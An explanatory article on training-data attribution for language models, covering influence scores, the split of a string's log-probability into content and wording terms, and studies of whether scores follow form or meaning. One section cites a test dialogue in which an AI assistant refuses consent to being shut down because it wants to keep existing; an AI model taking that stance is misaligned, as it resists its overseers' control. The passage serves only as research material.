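# Attributing the content of generated text, rather than its wording, to training data

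## Training-data attribution and the quantity it explains

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training document contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. They can be applied to image classifiers, but the models discussed here are large language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large corpus to continue text. Researchers use attribution to find mislabelled or harmful data, to choose data for further training, and to trace a statement in a model's output back to possible sources. The methods usually give every document a score and rank the documents that most encouraged the behaviour first.

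In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide the subject into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of training data to credit (single tokens, documents or whole sources), and how to measure the influence of those units on the behaviour. They call the measures of influence the core of the field, and note that these typically work the same way for any behaviour. This makes the choice of behaviour easy to overlook. It matters for text because "what the model said" can mean the exact words or the claim they express.

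### Probabilities, samples and teacher forcing

Given a prompt and any text that already follows it, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until the answer ends. This process, called sampling, can give different answers to the same prompt, so any answer a user sees is one of many the model could have produced.

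The same model can also score a string that already exists. Suppose the prompt is "Where should I keep bread?" and the string is "Not in the fridge". The program feeds in the prompt and reads off the probability of "Not", say 0.2. It then appends "Not" and reads off the probability of "in", say 0.9, and continues the same way for "the", 0.9, and "fridge", 0.5. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the fixed text supplies the context at every step instead of the model's own choices. The probability of the whole string is the product of these probabilities, here about 0.08 (*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, 2026). The product of hundreds of such numbers is tiny, so in practice one adds their logarithms instead, which gives this string a log-probability of about −2.5. Values closer to zero mean a more probable string.

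Training also uses teacher forcing. The loss on a document is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the true text before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss over the corpus.

Researchers attributing generated text typically sample an answer from the model, then treat it as a fixed string and score it by teacher forcing.

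### The counterfactual and the influence score

Training-data attribution concerns how a model would differ if a certain document had been missing from its training data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) formalizes this by giving each document a weight, 1 if it is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The training procedure maps the weights to the model's parameters, and a measurement function maps the parameters to a single number, such as the model's loss on a test example. A document's effect is the change in that number when its weight goes from 1 to 0.

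One could measure the effect of deleting a document by retraining the model without it. This is impractical for a large language model, because a single pretraining run is already very expensive and the corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents. The usual alternative is to use calculus on the existing model to work out how fast the quantity being explained would change if the document had infinitesimally more weight in training.

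The derivation is short. Suppose training has reached the parameters θ at which the average loss is lowest, so that its slope there is zero. Now add a small extra weight ε on the loss of document d. The lowest point shifts a little, to wherever the slope of the old average loss and the slope of the added term cancel. Near the old minimum the slope of the average loss grows in proportion to the distance moved, and the constant of proportionality is the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter. Solving for the shift gives −ε H⁻¹∇L(d, θ), where ∇L(d, θ) is the gradient of the document's loss. To see what the shift does to a measurement m, multiply by the gradient of m. Divided by ε, the result is the influence score:

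score(d, m) = −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

The last factor, ∇L(d, θ), has one entry per parameter and gives the direction in which the document's loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. The middle factor, the inverse Hessian, adjusts this step for the rest of the training data. Extra weight on d moves the parameters far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but only slightly where it curves steeply, because even a small move there sharply raises the loss on other documents. The first factor, ∇m(θ), gives the sensitivity of the measured quantity m to each parameter. A document gets a high score when it changes the parameters in a way that raises m.

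The meaning of a score's sign depends on m. A positive score marks a document that made the answer more likely if m is the answer's log-probability, but a harmful document if m is a loss, as in Zhu and Cangelosi's *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). Deng and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign because they estimate the effect of removing the document, which corresponds to an ε of −1/N for a corpus of N documents.

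### Methods that approximate the score

Nobody can compute this formula exactly for a large model, because it requires the inverse of the Hessian, which would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with eight billion parameters. Gradient-based attribution methods differ mainly in how they avoid this computation.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The method leaves out the Hessian and instead follows the training run, adding up the product of the document's gradient and the test case's gradient over saved checkpoints. On a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate behind it correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that sampling the run at only a few checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

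EK-FAC approximates the Hessian by treating each layer of the network separately and replacing that layer's block with a product of two much smaller matrices, which a computer can invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, though they included only some of each network's parameters and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

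*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages over several trained models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which combines parts of earlier methods. TrackStar rescales each gradient entry by its typical size, projects the gradient down to 65,536 numbers, applies an approximate Hessian, and scales every vector to the same length so that documents with large overall gradients do not top every ranking. Chang and colleagues ran it on an eight-billion-parameter model and its entire 160-billion-token corpus.

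For neural networks, such scores often approximate the counterfactual poorly. Their derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and large models satisfy neither condition. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly. They argue that the scores instead approximate the effect of nudging the finished model towards a document while penalising any departure from its present parameters and outputs. Ilyas and Engstrom computed the derivative exactly, by differentiating through the whole training run, and used it to predict the effect of removing random 1% subsets of the data. For an image classifier, their predictions correlated at 0.96 with the true losses, against 0.25 for existing methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model trained on instruction data, they reached 0.97, while existing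 methods did no better than guessing. The method requires a training run with fixed randomness that responds smoothly to changes in the data, and the language-model result covers instruction tuning rather than pretraining. The counterfactual is therefore predictable in at least some settings, but the less compute-intensive scores available for pretraining corpora are rough, and a document's exact place in a ranking is not very reliable.

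Studies usually compare these methods with a baseline that uses no model, such as BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight and ignoring word order. BM25 contains no information about what any model learned, so a gradient method that only reproduces its ranking gives no information about the model. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues used a variant of BM25 in some experiments to cut the corpus to 10,000 candidates per query. They warned that this would hide some of the most interesting cases, where a document influences an answer with which it shares few words. Like BM25, the method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses no gradients, but it retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are closest to those of the output. The paper explicitly presents this as a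 proxy for influence and makes no causal claim.

### The measurement function

Every gradient-based method needs a measurement function m, which takes the model's parameters and returns one number. The function must be differentiable, meaning that the number changes smoothly as the parameters change. The probability of a sampled answer qualifies, but a yes-or-no verdict on that answer does not. Other papers call m the "target function", "model output function" or "behaviour of interest". Park and colleagues observe that the right function depends on the setting, and *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any differentiable function of the parameters.

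In the formula, everything to the right of ∇m(θ) depends only on the document and the training data. This part is the document's shift, the direction in which extra weight on the document moves the parameters. The score is the product of the shift and the gradient of m, so it is linear in the gradient. Doubling the gradient doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Averaging two measurement functions gives each document the average of its two scores. However, a measurement function whose gradient points in a different direction can change the ranking, even though the model and the documents stay the same.

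The ranking of training documents depends on the measurement function m. For example, in a model with two parameters, suppose document A shifts the parameters by (2, 1) and document B shifts them by (0.5, 2). If the gradient of m is (1, 0), A scores 2 and B scores 0.5. If it is (0, 1), A scores 1 and B scores 2. Averaging the two measurement functions gives A 1.5 and B 1.25. Each ranking is correct for the measurement function used.

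Training-data attribution for language models usually explains the log-probability of one exact output string, or string measurement. Grosse and colleagues measure the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, and Chang and colleagues use the gradient of the loss on the completion's tokens. A string measurement is an obvious choice because it has the same form as the training loss and can be computed in a single teacher-forced pass. It is also a sum over tokens, so every token contributes to the score, including those that affect only the answer's wording and not what it claims.

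Studies also use other measurement functions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) has a model name two intermediate items before its answer, and measures only the log-probability of the correct final item among 31 candidates, regardless of the probability of the earlier steps. Park and colleagues use the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. Chang and colleagues used that function in their replication of TRAK to find sentences that state a given fact. It did fairly well among a few hundred candidates, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 (a score of 1 would put a correct sentence first every time), but fell to 0.001 among 19.6 million. They attribute the failure largely to the output function, the way TRAK corrects its gradients, and the lack of a step that scales gradients to equal length. Because several things differed at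 once, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the measurement function, but it does show that the choice matters.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why her bread goes hard in the fridge, and it answers, "Cold makes the starch firm up sooner, so a loaf goes stale quicker in the fridge than on the counter." No training document contains this sentence. One document, a food-science article on how starch recrystallises at low temperatures, makes the same point in almost none of the same words. Another, a page of household tips, includes the line "Milk goes off quicker on the counter than in the fridge", which has much of the phrasing but nothing about bread. Either could have raised the probability of the chatbot's exact sentence, and a string measurement would count both effects. But she wants to know where the claim came from. Is there a measurement function that would rank the article first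 for the right reason, and does her question always have an answer?

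## Why the probability of one string rewards shared wording

The chatbot could have explained the stale bread in many other sentences. "Starch hardens faster in the cold, which is why refrigerated bread goes stale early" makes the same claim, and the model had a small probability of producing it. A string measurement tracks only the sentence the model sampled. Its value depends both on how likely the model is to make the claim and on how likely it is to choose those particular words when it does.

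Wording can change which answer a language model picks. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest string probability. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model can give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which expresses the same idea but is not an option, and leave very little for "Whirlpool bath". GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA". Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability given the question by its probability after a neutral phrase. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from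 33.2% to 58.0% on a science test, though it fell on a few others.

### The content term and the wording term

Let x be the prompt and y the model's answer. The meaning class C is the set of all answers that mean the same as y in reply to x. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) distinguishes between sentences that use exactly the same symbols, have the same grammatical form, or have the same meaning. Only meaning matters for C. The class therefore includes the sentence about refrigerated bread, although its grammar differs from that of the chatbot's sentence. It excludes "Milk goes off quicker on the counter than in the fridge", which shares much of the chatbot sentence's grammar but means something else.

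The probability that the model makes the claim in any words is the sum over the class:

p(C|x) = Σ p(y′|x), over all y′ in C

The sampled answer's share of that total is the probability of these exact words, given that the model makes the claim:

p(y|x,C) = p(y|x) / p(C|x)

Multiplying both sides by p(C|x) and taking logarithms gives

log p(y|x) = log p(C|x) + log p(y|x,C)

The first quantity on the right is the content term and the second is the wording term. The identity holds exactly for every model and prompt, and it does not require listing the members of C, which would be impossible for most real answers.

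It also holds for any set that contains y, even a badly chosen one, so the size of each term depends on which strings are included in the class. If y is the only member, the wording term is zero and the string's probability is the claim's probability. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) comes close to this extreme because it includes the choice of sentence in the intended message. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" then count as two messages, each with only one grammatical wording. This is convenient for studying grammar but would be a poor choice for tracing where a claim came from.

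Because influence scores are linear in the gradient of the measurement function, every score on a string splits in the same way:

score(d, log p(y|x)) = score(d, log p(C|x)) + score(d, log p(y|x,C))

The content part estimates how much extra weight on document d would raise the probability of the claim. The wording part estimates how much that weight would raise the sampled sentence's share of this probability, which is spread over all the ways of making the claim. The total can be high even when the content part is zero or negative.

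Some methods modify the formula in ways that can disturb this sum. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scales every gradient to the same length, as TrackStar does. Scaling the documents' gradients preserves the sum. Scaling the answer's gradient multiplies all the scores for that answer by one constant, and the two parts still add up if both are divided by the length of the whole string's gradient. Taking an absolute value does break the sum. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* ranks training passages by the absolute size of a change in loss, so a passage that makes the answer less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely.

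Linearity also makes it possible to cancel some of the wording. Sindlinger and colleagues take a correct sentence and a nearly identical wrong one, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", score each training sentence against both, and subtract one score from the other. The words "Paris is in" have the same probability in both sentences, so in the plain formula they drop out and only the choice between "France" and "Germany" remains. With gradients scaled to equal length, the cancellation is only approximate. In their experiments, the subtraction made a large difference for two of four grammatical patterns and rather little for facts. To apply it to a chatbot's answer, someone would have to supply a wrong counterpart that differs only in the claim, and already know which of the two is right.

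### An example with a lighthouse

The figures in this example are made up. Someone asks a model what powers a certain lighthouse, and the correct answer is the tide. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model can give that answer in only two ways, "It runs on a tidal turbine" and "Tides power it", and that all its other answers are wrong. The model generates "It runs on a tidal turbine".

Document A is about a diesel ferry. It contains sentences such as "It runs on a marine engine" and does not mention the lighthouse or tides. Document B is a maintenance report explaining that the lamp gets its electricity from the rise and fall of the sea. Giving each document extra weight during training would change the model's probabilities as follows.

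| Answer | Present model | More weight on A | More weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It runs on a tidal turbine" | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.3015 |
| "Tides power it" | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.1085 |
| Something wrong | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.590 |
| Either correct answer, p(C\|x) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.410 |

The changes in the logarithms of these probabilities stand in for influence scores, which would estimate the same changes from slopes.

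| Measurement | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| String, log p(y\|x) | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| Content term, log p(C\|x) | 0 | 0.0247 |
| Wording term, log p(y\|x,C) | 0.0100 | −0.0197 |

The string measurement ranks the ferry document first, with twice the score of the maintenance report. But the ferry document doesn't make the model any more likely to generate the claim that the lighthouse runs on the tide. It only moves 0.003 of probability from one correct wording of that claim to the other.

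Document B raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.400 to 0.410, but most of the gain goes to "Tides power it". The sampled sentence's share of that probability falls from 75% to about 73.5%, and this negative wording part cancels most of the positive content part. A string measurement can therefore remove most of a document's credit for a claim because the document mainly raised the probability of other wordings.

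The ranking also depends on which string the program happens to sample. If it had sampled "Tides power it", document A would have scored −0.0305 and document B 0.0816. The content parts would still have been 0 and 0.0247, because p(C|x) is the same whichever member of the class the program samples.

A term's size does not predict its effect on the scores, because a score depends on how much a document can change the term. In this model, the string's log-probability is −1.204, the sum of a content term of −0.916 and a wording term of −0.288. The wording term is less than a quarter of the total, but it accounts for all of document A's score.

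### Many tokens of phrasing, few of the claim

Most real answers are longer than the lighthouse sentence, and more of their words have little to do with the claim. The chatbot's sentence about bread has twenty words. The user had already mentioned the bread, the fridge and the hardness, so the answer's new content is mainly in "cold", "starch" and "firm up". Most of the other words repeat the question or are there for grammar, but a string measurement includes them too.

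Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this imbalance in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*. They deleted one token at a time from a model's answer, used a second model to judge how far the meaning changed, and compared that change with the token's share of the answer's total negative log-probability. They tested ten sampled answers from OPT-13b, a model with 13 billion parameters, for each question in a reading-comprehension dataset. Most tokens mattered little to the meaning, and together these tokens accounted for most of the total. In one example, the model was asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and replied "density of an object". Only "density" answers the question, yet "of" contributes a very large part of the total. The test is rough, because a sentence often keeps its meaning when a single word is deleted, even if that word is important.

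The identity gives another way to estimate the proportions. Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, applied it to 20 spoken stories that the linguist William Labov collected in interviews. They first had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compute the probability of each clause given the story up to that point. GPT-4 then rewrote the story clause by clause in different words. Llama scored the original clauses again, given the rewritten version and a note that the two texts told the same story. Because the meaning was now known in advance, the remaining improbability had to come from the wording, and subtracting it from the total left the part due to meaning.

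On average, a clause carried about 40 bits of information, where each bit halves the probability, and about 20 of those bits came from the wording. Even if a listener already knows what the speaker means, the exact clause has a probability of roughly one in a million. The method assumes that every clause has a single meaning in its context, and its estimates are noisy enough that the meaning of some clauses came out with negative information, which is impossible. The stories are also transcribed human speech, full of repetitions and hesitations, and the wording of a model's answers may well be more predictable.

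### How shared phrasing enters the gradient

The arithmetic shows that a document can score high on wording alone. Documents with the same phrasing tend to do so because of how a network's gradient is built up. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write out the gradient token by token in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, following a decomposition that Grosse and colleagues used. In each linear layer, every token position contributes the product of two vectors. One is the layer's input at that position, which represents the text so far. The other is an error signal, which gives the change in the layer's output that would make the actual next token more probable.

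Without the Hessian, the score of a document for an answer is a sum over all pairs of positions, one in the document and one in the answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two inputs multiplied by the similarity of the two error signals. A pair therefore contributes most when the layer represents the preceding text similarly in both places and the same token comes next. The words "It runs on a" in the ferry document form such pairs with the same words in the lighthouse answer. The maintenance report can match the answer only through the claim, which requires the layer to represent "the rise and fall of the sea" much as it represents "tidal".

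*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's internal representation of a prompt is closer to that of a true paraphrase or to that of a distractor that shares the prompt's words but not its meaning. The later layers separate paraphrases from distractors more reliably than the earlier ones. This suggests that scores that add up contributions from many layers will include some in which similar words matter more than similar meaning. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison concerns representations of whole prompts and not gradients. It also doesn't show how strongly real rankings follow phrasing, which may depend on the size of the model, as Sindlinger and colleagues note from earlier work.

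### Tokens the model already predicts with confidence

The measurement can also leave out the claim even when a word in the answer states it plainly. This happens because of the ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token.

A language model first computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The derivative of −log p with respect to the correct token's logit is −(1 − p). With respect to any other token's logit, the derivative is that token's own probability, and these probabilities add up to 1 − p. As p approaches 1, every entry of the gradient goes to zero. Yu and colleagues isolate the effect by comparing the ordinary loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)):

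∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and √2. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p times as long, so a token that the model predicts with confidence contributes very little. At p = 0.99 the gradient's length is at most 0.014, while at p = 0.10 it is at least 0.9, over sixty times as much. Gradients with respect to the parameters include a further factor that varies between tokens, so the ratio between them can differ.

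In the bread example, a model that has learned the chemistry might give "starch" a probability of 0.99 after "Cold makes the". It may then spread its probability across "firm up", "harden" and "set", and later across "sooner", "faster" and "quicker". The word that names the cause would then contribute almost no gradient, while the choices between near-synonyms would contribute plenty. The better the model has learned the claim, the less the claim contributes to the string measurement.

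The same algebra applies to the whole meaning class, with p(C|x) in place of p. If almost every sample contains the claim, the gradient of the content term is also close to zero, so nearly all of the string's gradient comes from wording.

A token at probability 0.99 can hardly become more probable, so a score that estimates the effect of giving a document slightly more weight should be small. But the same score can badly underestimate the effect of removing documents. At p = 0.99 the log-odds are about 4.6. Suppose that removing certain documents would lower them by 5, which would reduce p to 0.40. The log-probability would fall by about 0.91, but multiplying 5 by the slope of log-probability against log-odds at p = 0.99, which is 0.01, predicts a fall of only 0.05. Someone who asks where a claim came from usually wants to know about the larger fall.

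Yu and colleagues studied this factor, 1 − p, in the training documents. A fact-bearing token there loses its gradient once the model has learned to predict it, and they found that log-odds gradients bring such tokens back to the top. They also note that TRAK, which starts from log-odds, multiplies an average 1 − p back in. Their test questions all had one-token answers, so the answer's own factor of 1 − p multiplied every document's score equally and could not change the ranking. In a longer answer each token has its own factor, so the ranking can change. This follows from the algebra, but their experiments do not measure how large the effect is.

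### When the exact string is the right target

Some questions are about the wording itself. If a model produces a line of verse and a reader asks who wrote it, a training document that only paraphrases the line doesn't answer the question. The class C then contains only that line, so the wording term is zero and the string and content measurements are the same.

The same applies to verbatim memorization, where a model reproduces a passage of its training data word for word. Once a model is well into a memorized passage, it predicts each next token almost with certainty, so the 1 − p factor is close to zero and most of the gradient comes from the opening words, where the model could still have continued differently. A plain text search of the corpus will often find the source with less computation, but it cannot establish that the model would have failed to recite the passage without that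 copy.

Style is a less clear case. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* tests it on a small model trained only on books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older literature. The researchers gave the model one sentence from an excerpt it had not seen in training and let it continue. They trained one copy of the model slightly towards the continuation and another slightly away from it, and ranked the training passages by how much their loss differed between the two copies. To check a ranking, they trained the original model on the top passages for a single step and measured how much the probability of the exact continuation changed. It changed by 98% with one passage and 471% with twenty. For a second model, trained on Wikipedia and tested on factual sentences, the changes were 134% and 77% respectively.

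The paper concludes that stylistic influence is typically spread across many passages. That is plausible, but the two models are hard to compare. The Gutenberg corpus had 2 million tokens and the Wikipedia corpus had 230 million. Even randomly chosen passages changed the probability of the Gutenberg continuations by 43% to 54%, compared with less than 10% for Wikipedia. The check also uses the probability of the exact string, which suits questions about style but favours passages with shared wording when the question is about facts. On Wikipedia, the passage that BM25 ranked first changed that probability by 159%, more than the gradient method's first choice did.

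The probability of a string is not quite the right measure even for style. A continuation about a shipwreck can become more probable because of a training passage in the same style or because of any passage about shipwrecks. Someone interested only in style would want the wording term, log p(y|x,C), without the content term.

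## Whether influence scores follow form or content in language models

The string measurement lets shared wording raise a document's score, but the algebra does not settle how much this affects real rankings. Experiments on language models have given conflicting results, and two 2026 papers cite Grosse and colleagues for opposite conclusions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite them for the view that surface structure largely drives influence scores, while Kim, Jung and colleagues, in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, cite them among the closest evidence that the scores reflect something more abstract. Both readings have some support, because Grosse and colleagues found different patterns in models of different sizes.

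### Small and large models

Grosse and colleagues compared a model with 810 million parameters to one with 52 billion. In one of their test dialogues, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue existing.

In the small model, the twenty highest-ranked training passages all shared short runs of tokens with this reply but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing" without a nearby bishop. Another was about an Israeli coalition government with no right to "continue existing". In the large model, the top passages had few words in common with the reply but shared its theme. In the highest-ranked passage, a spaceship's computer called Hal pleads with the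 crew to stay. Another follows a man struggling to survive in a desert. A third, from a search that first filtered the corpus by shared words, is a conversation between the body parts of a chronically ill person.

According to Grosse and colleagues, larger models typically generalize at a more abstract level, and for some of the more sophisticated behaviours a sensible pattern appeared only in the largest models. This evidence comes from reading the top passages, though, where theme and form are mixed. The Hal passage is also a dialogue with a polite machine, and one of its lines, "I enjoy working with human beings", resembles the assistant's "I enjoy living and learning". A reader cannot tell from such an example how much of the score comes from the theme rather than the manner of speaking.

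In the same study, however, influence fell almost to zero when Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of the key phrases. Suppose a prompt reads "The lighthouse gets its power from" and the model continues with "the tide". A training sentence that mentions the lighthouse before the tide could score highly, while "The tide powers the lighthouse" would score close to zero, although it makes the same claim.

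This is unsurprising, because the gradients at two positions match best when similar text precedes the same token. In the reversed sentence, "tide" comes before any mention of the lighthouse, so training on it mainly teaches the model to predict "lighthouse" from "tide". The low score may therefore be correct. If a model learns little about completing the prompt from the reversed sentence, the sensitivity to form comes from how the model learns, and a better attribution method would not remove it.

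In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar reliance on shared tokens using a method that needs no Hessian. They start from the trained model and take many small, partly random steps through nearby parameter settings where the training loss stays low. At each step they record the loss on every training passage and on the query. The more closely a passage's loss rises and falls with the query's, the higher its influence score.

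Kreer and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a reply from Grosse and colleagues' collection in which an assistant describes its objective. The highest-ranked of 400 training passages matched the reply on full stops, on the related words "service", "services" and "serving", and on "for" and "to". Kreer and colleagues interpret this as the pattern seen in small models, but they say that neither their method nor EK-FAC did well in this test. A sample of 400 passages may contain nothing about an assistant's goals, in which case any method could find only shared tokens.

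Kreer and colleagues' method worked better when comparing single tokens than whole passages. Tokens that strongly influenced each other included translations ("She" and the French "elle"), a numeral and its spelling ("3" and "three"), and related words such as "objectives" and "goals". These links involve the meanings of single words, not whole claims. The scores also predicted the results of retraining poorly. When the researchers fine-tuned a model of 14 million parameters on random halves of a dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.11 for their method and 0.22 for EK-FAC, with standard deviations of more than 0.1.

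In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) studied the pretraining documents behind the answers of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They concluded that the models' reasoning is driven by procedural knowledge in pretraining, which is knowledge of how to do something, such as solving an equation, rather than of one particular answer. Kim and colleagues count this study among those that found increasingly abstract relationships between documents and answers.

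The results for facts are more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues' 500 highest-ranked documents included support for the fact in question in only 30% to 55% of cases. The finding on reasoning does not by itself show whether the scores follow procedure or form, because a document that shows how to solve a kind of problem probably also shares notation and layout with a worked answer.

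### A rewritten text and its source

A more direct test is to rewrite a training text and check whether the scores still point to the original. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, using a method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a result among contributors by averaging what each adds to every group it could join. Applying this rule directly to training data would require training a model on a huge number of subsets, so they instead apply it to each training step, where the change in loss is small enough to approximate.

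In the simplest version, a document's value is a sum over every training step that used the document. TracIn estimates this sum from a few checkpoints. A second-order version adds an interaction term so that near-duplicates share the credit.

Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on the Pile, a large public text corpus, without its copyrighted parts. They had GPT-4 rewrite a training text to varying degrees and ranked about 320,000 training texts by their value for each new version. The table shows the original text's average rank, where 1 is the top.

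| Method | Partly identical | Paraphrase | Significant paraphrase | Similar topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 20,917.3 |
| Influence function | 1 | 1 | 39.3 | 292 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | 1 | 1 | 32.3 | 145.6 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second order | 1 | 1 | 32 | 141.6 |

Wang and colleagues describe the similar-topic version as a complete rewrite that keeps the topic, and conclude that a text can contribute to an output that does not resemble it. In their example, the original is a Wikipedia article about a band that recruited new musicians in 2012, and the rewrite is a short story about a classical violinist who meets a jazz band. Both are about musicians, but the story makes none of the article's claims. The original ranked in the top 0.05% by the Shapley method and only in the top 7% by BM25, which shows that gradient scores can connect texts by topic when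 the words differ.

The result for significant paraphrases bears more directly on where a claim came from, because these paraphrases change the wording but keep most of the content. On them, BM25 did better than every gradient method, presumably because a paraphrase keeps names and other rare words. The gradient methods ranked about thirty or more other texts above the true source. If those texts shared the paraphrase's style, a likely cause would be that the methods score the exact string rather than its content, but we can't establish that from the ranks alone.

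*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) describes a score that can connect two texts with no words in common. The method uses only the gradient of the word embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A text changes only the rows of the tokens it contains, so two sentences with different words would score zero. However, many models add a start marker and an end marker to every input, and the gradients for those markers depend on the whole sentence. In one example, the similarity of the marker gradients was 1.15 for two sentences that both used a negation and had similar words, such as "annoying" and "boring", and −0.05 for a pair with less in common. The example comes from a classification task, where the model outputs a label rather than text.

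### The same questions in different answer formats

Form and content usually go together in test data. General-knowledge questions are often multiple choice, for instance, so similar gradients could reflect either the knowledge tested or the format. Kim and colleagues separated the two by putting the same questions into several formats.

They used five English benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of computer code). Each appeared in seven answer formats, making 35 datasets. They grouped the formats into three classes: two binary judgements (True/False and Yes/No), four multiple-choice formats with options labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d, and one that asks for the answer in JSON, a notation for structured data.

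For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens alone. They left out the input and output embedding tables, where shared vocabulary could raise the similarity, and compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers. They then compared two datasets by averaging the cosine between their gradients over all pairs of examples. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

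Single gradients are noisy, which pulls the average cosine between two datasets towards zero. To correct for this, they divided that average by the square root of the product of the two within-dataset averages, each taken over pairs of different examples. For example, if the average cosine is 0.08 between the datasets and 0.2 within each, the corrected cosine is 0.08/√(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.4.

The corrected cosine was near 0.4 for datasets from different benchmarks with the same class of format, and near 0 for datasets from the same benchmark with different classes of format. The 280 pairs that shared neither benchmark nor class averaged −0.001, so sharing the questions made almost no difference. A set of mathematics problems with options A–D was more similar to trivia questions with options 1–4 than to the same mathematics problems in True/False form.

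The result held for eight models from four families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten points in the pretraining of one model, OLMo, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and after each later stage of its training. The same was true at ten points in the pretraining of a Pythia model.

Kim and colleagues also examined LESS, which people use to choose training data. Mengzhou Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) built it to pick examples for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. LESS ranks a pool of examples by how well their gradients match those of a target benchmark and keeps the top 5%. Its developers say that matching gradients goes beyond surface form and identifies examples of the necessary reasoning skills.

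Kim and colleagues classified the 13,533 examples that LESS had selected for each of three targets from a pool of about 270,000. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. For BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common. For TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, short answers were 1.9 times as common. The pool contained no data from any of these tests. The simple rules used for classification agreed with human labels on 27 of 30 examples. Counting worked reasoning a different way lowered the BBH figure to 1.7.

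The ratios can make the shift towards letter answers look larger than it was. Letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, so even at 3.7 times that share they were about 3% of the MMLU selection. The drop in long free-form answers changed the selection more, since they made up 68% of the pool but only a fifth of that share, or about 14%, of the selection. Most of the selected examples must therefore have been short answers, yes-or-no answers and worked reasoning. This still suggests that LESS favoured the target's kind of answer, but in a broader sense than the letter format.

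Kim and colleagues cite earlier signs of the same tendency. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for harmless examples whose gradients matched those of harmful data and mostly found lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. Yuxi Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used influence scores to study why models express confidence in an answer, and the scores picked out surface markers of certainty rather than relevant content.

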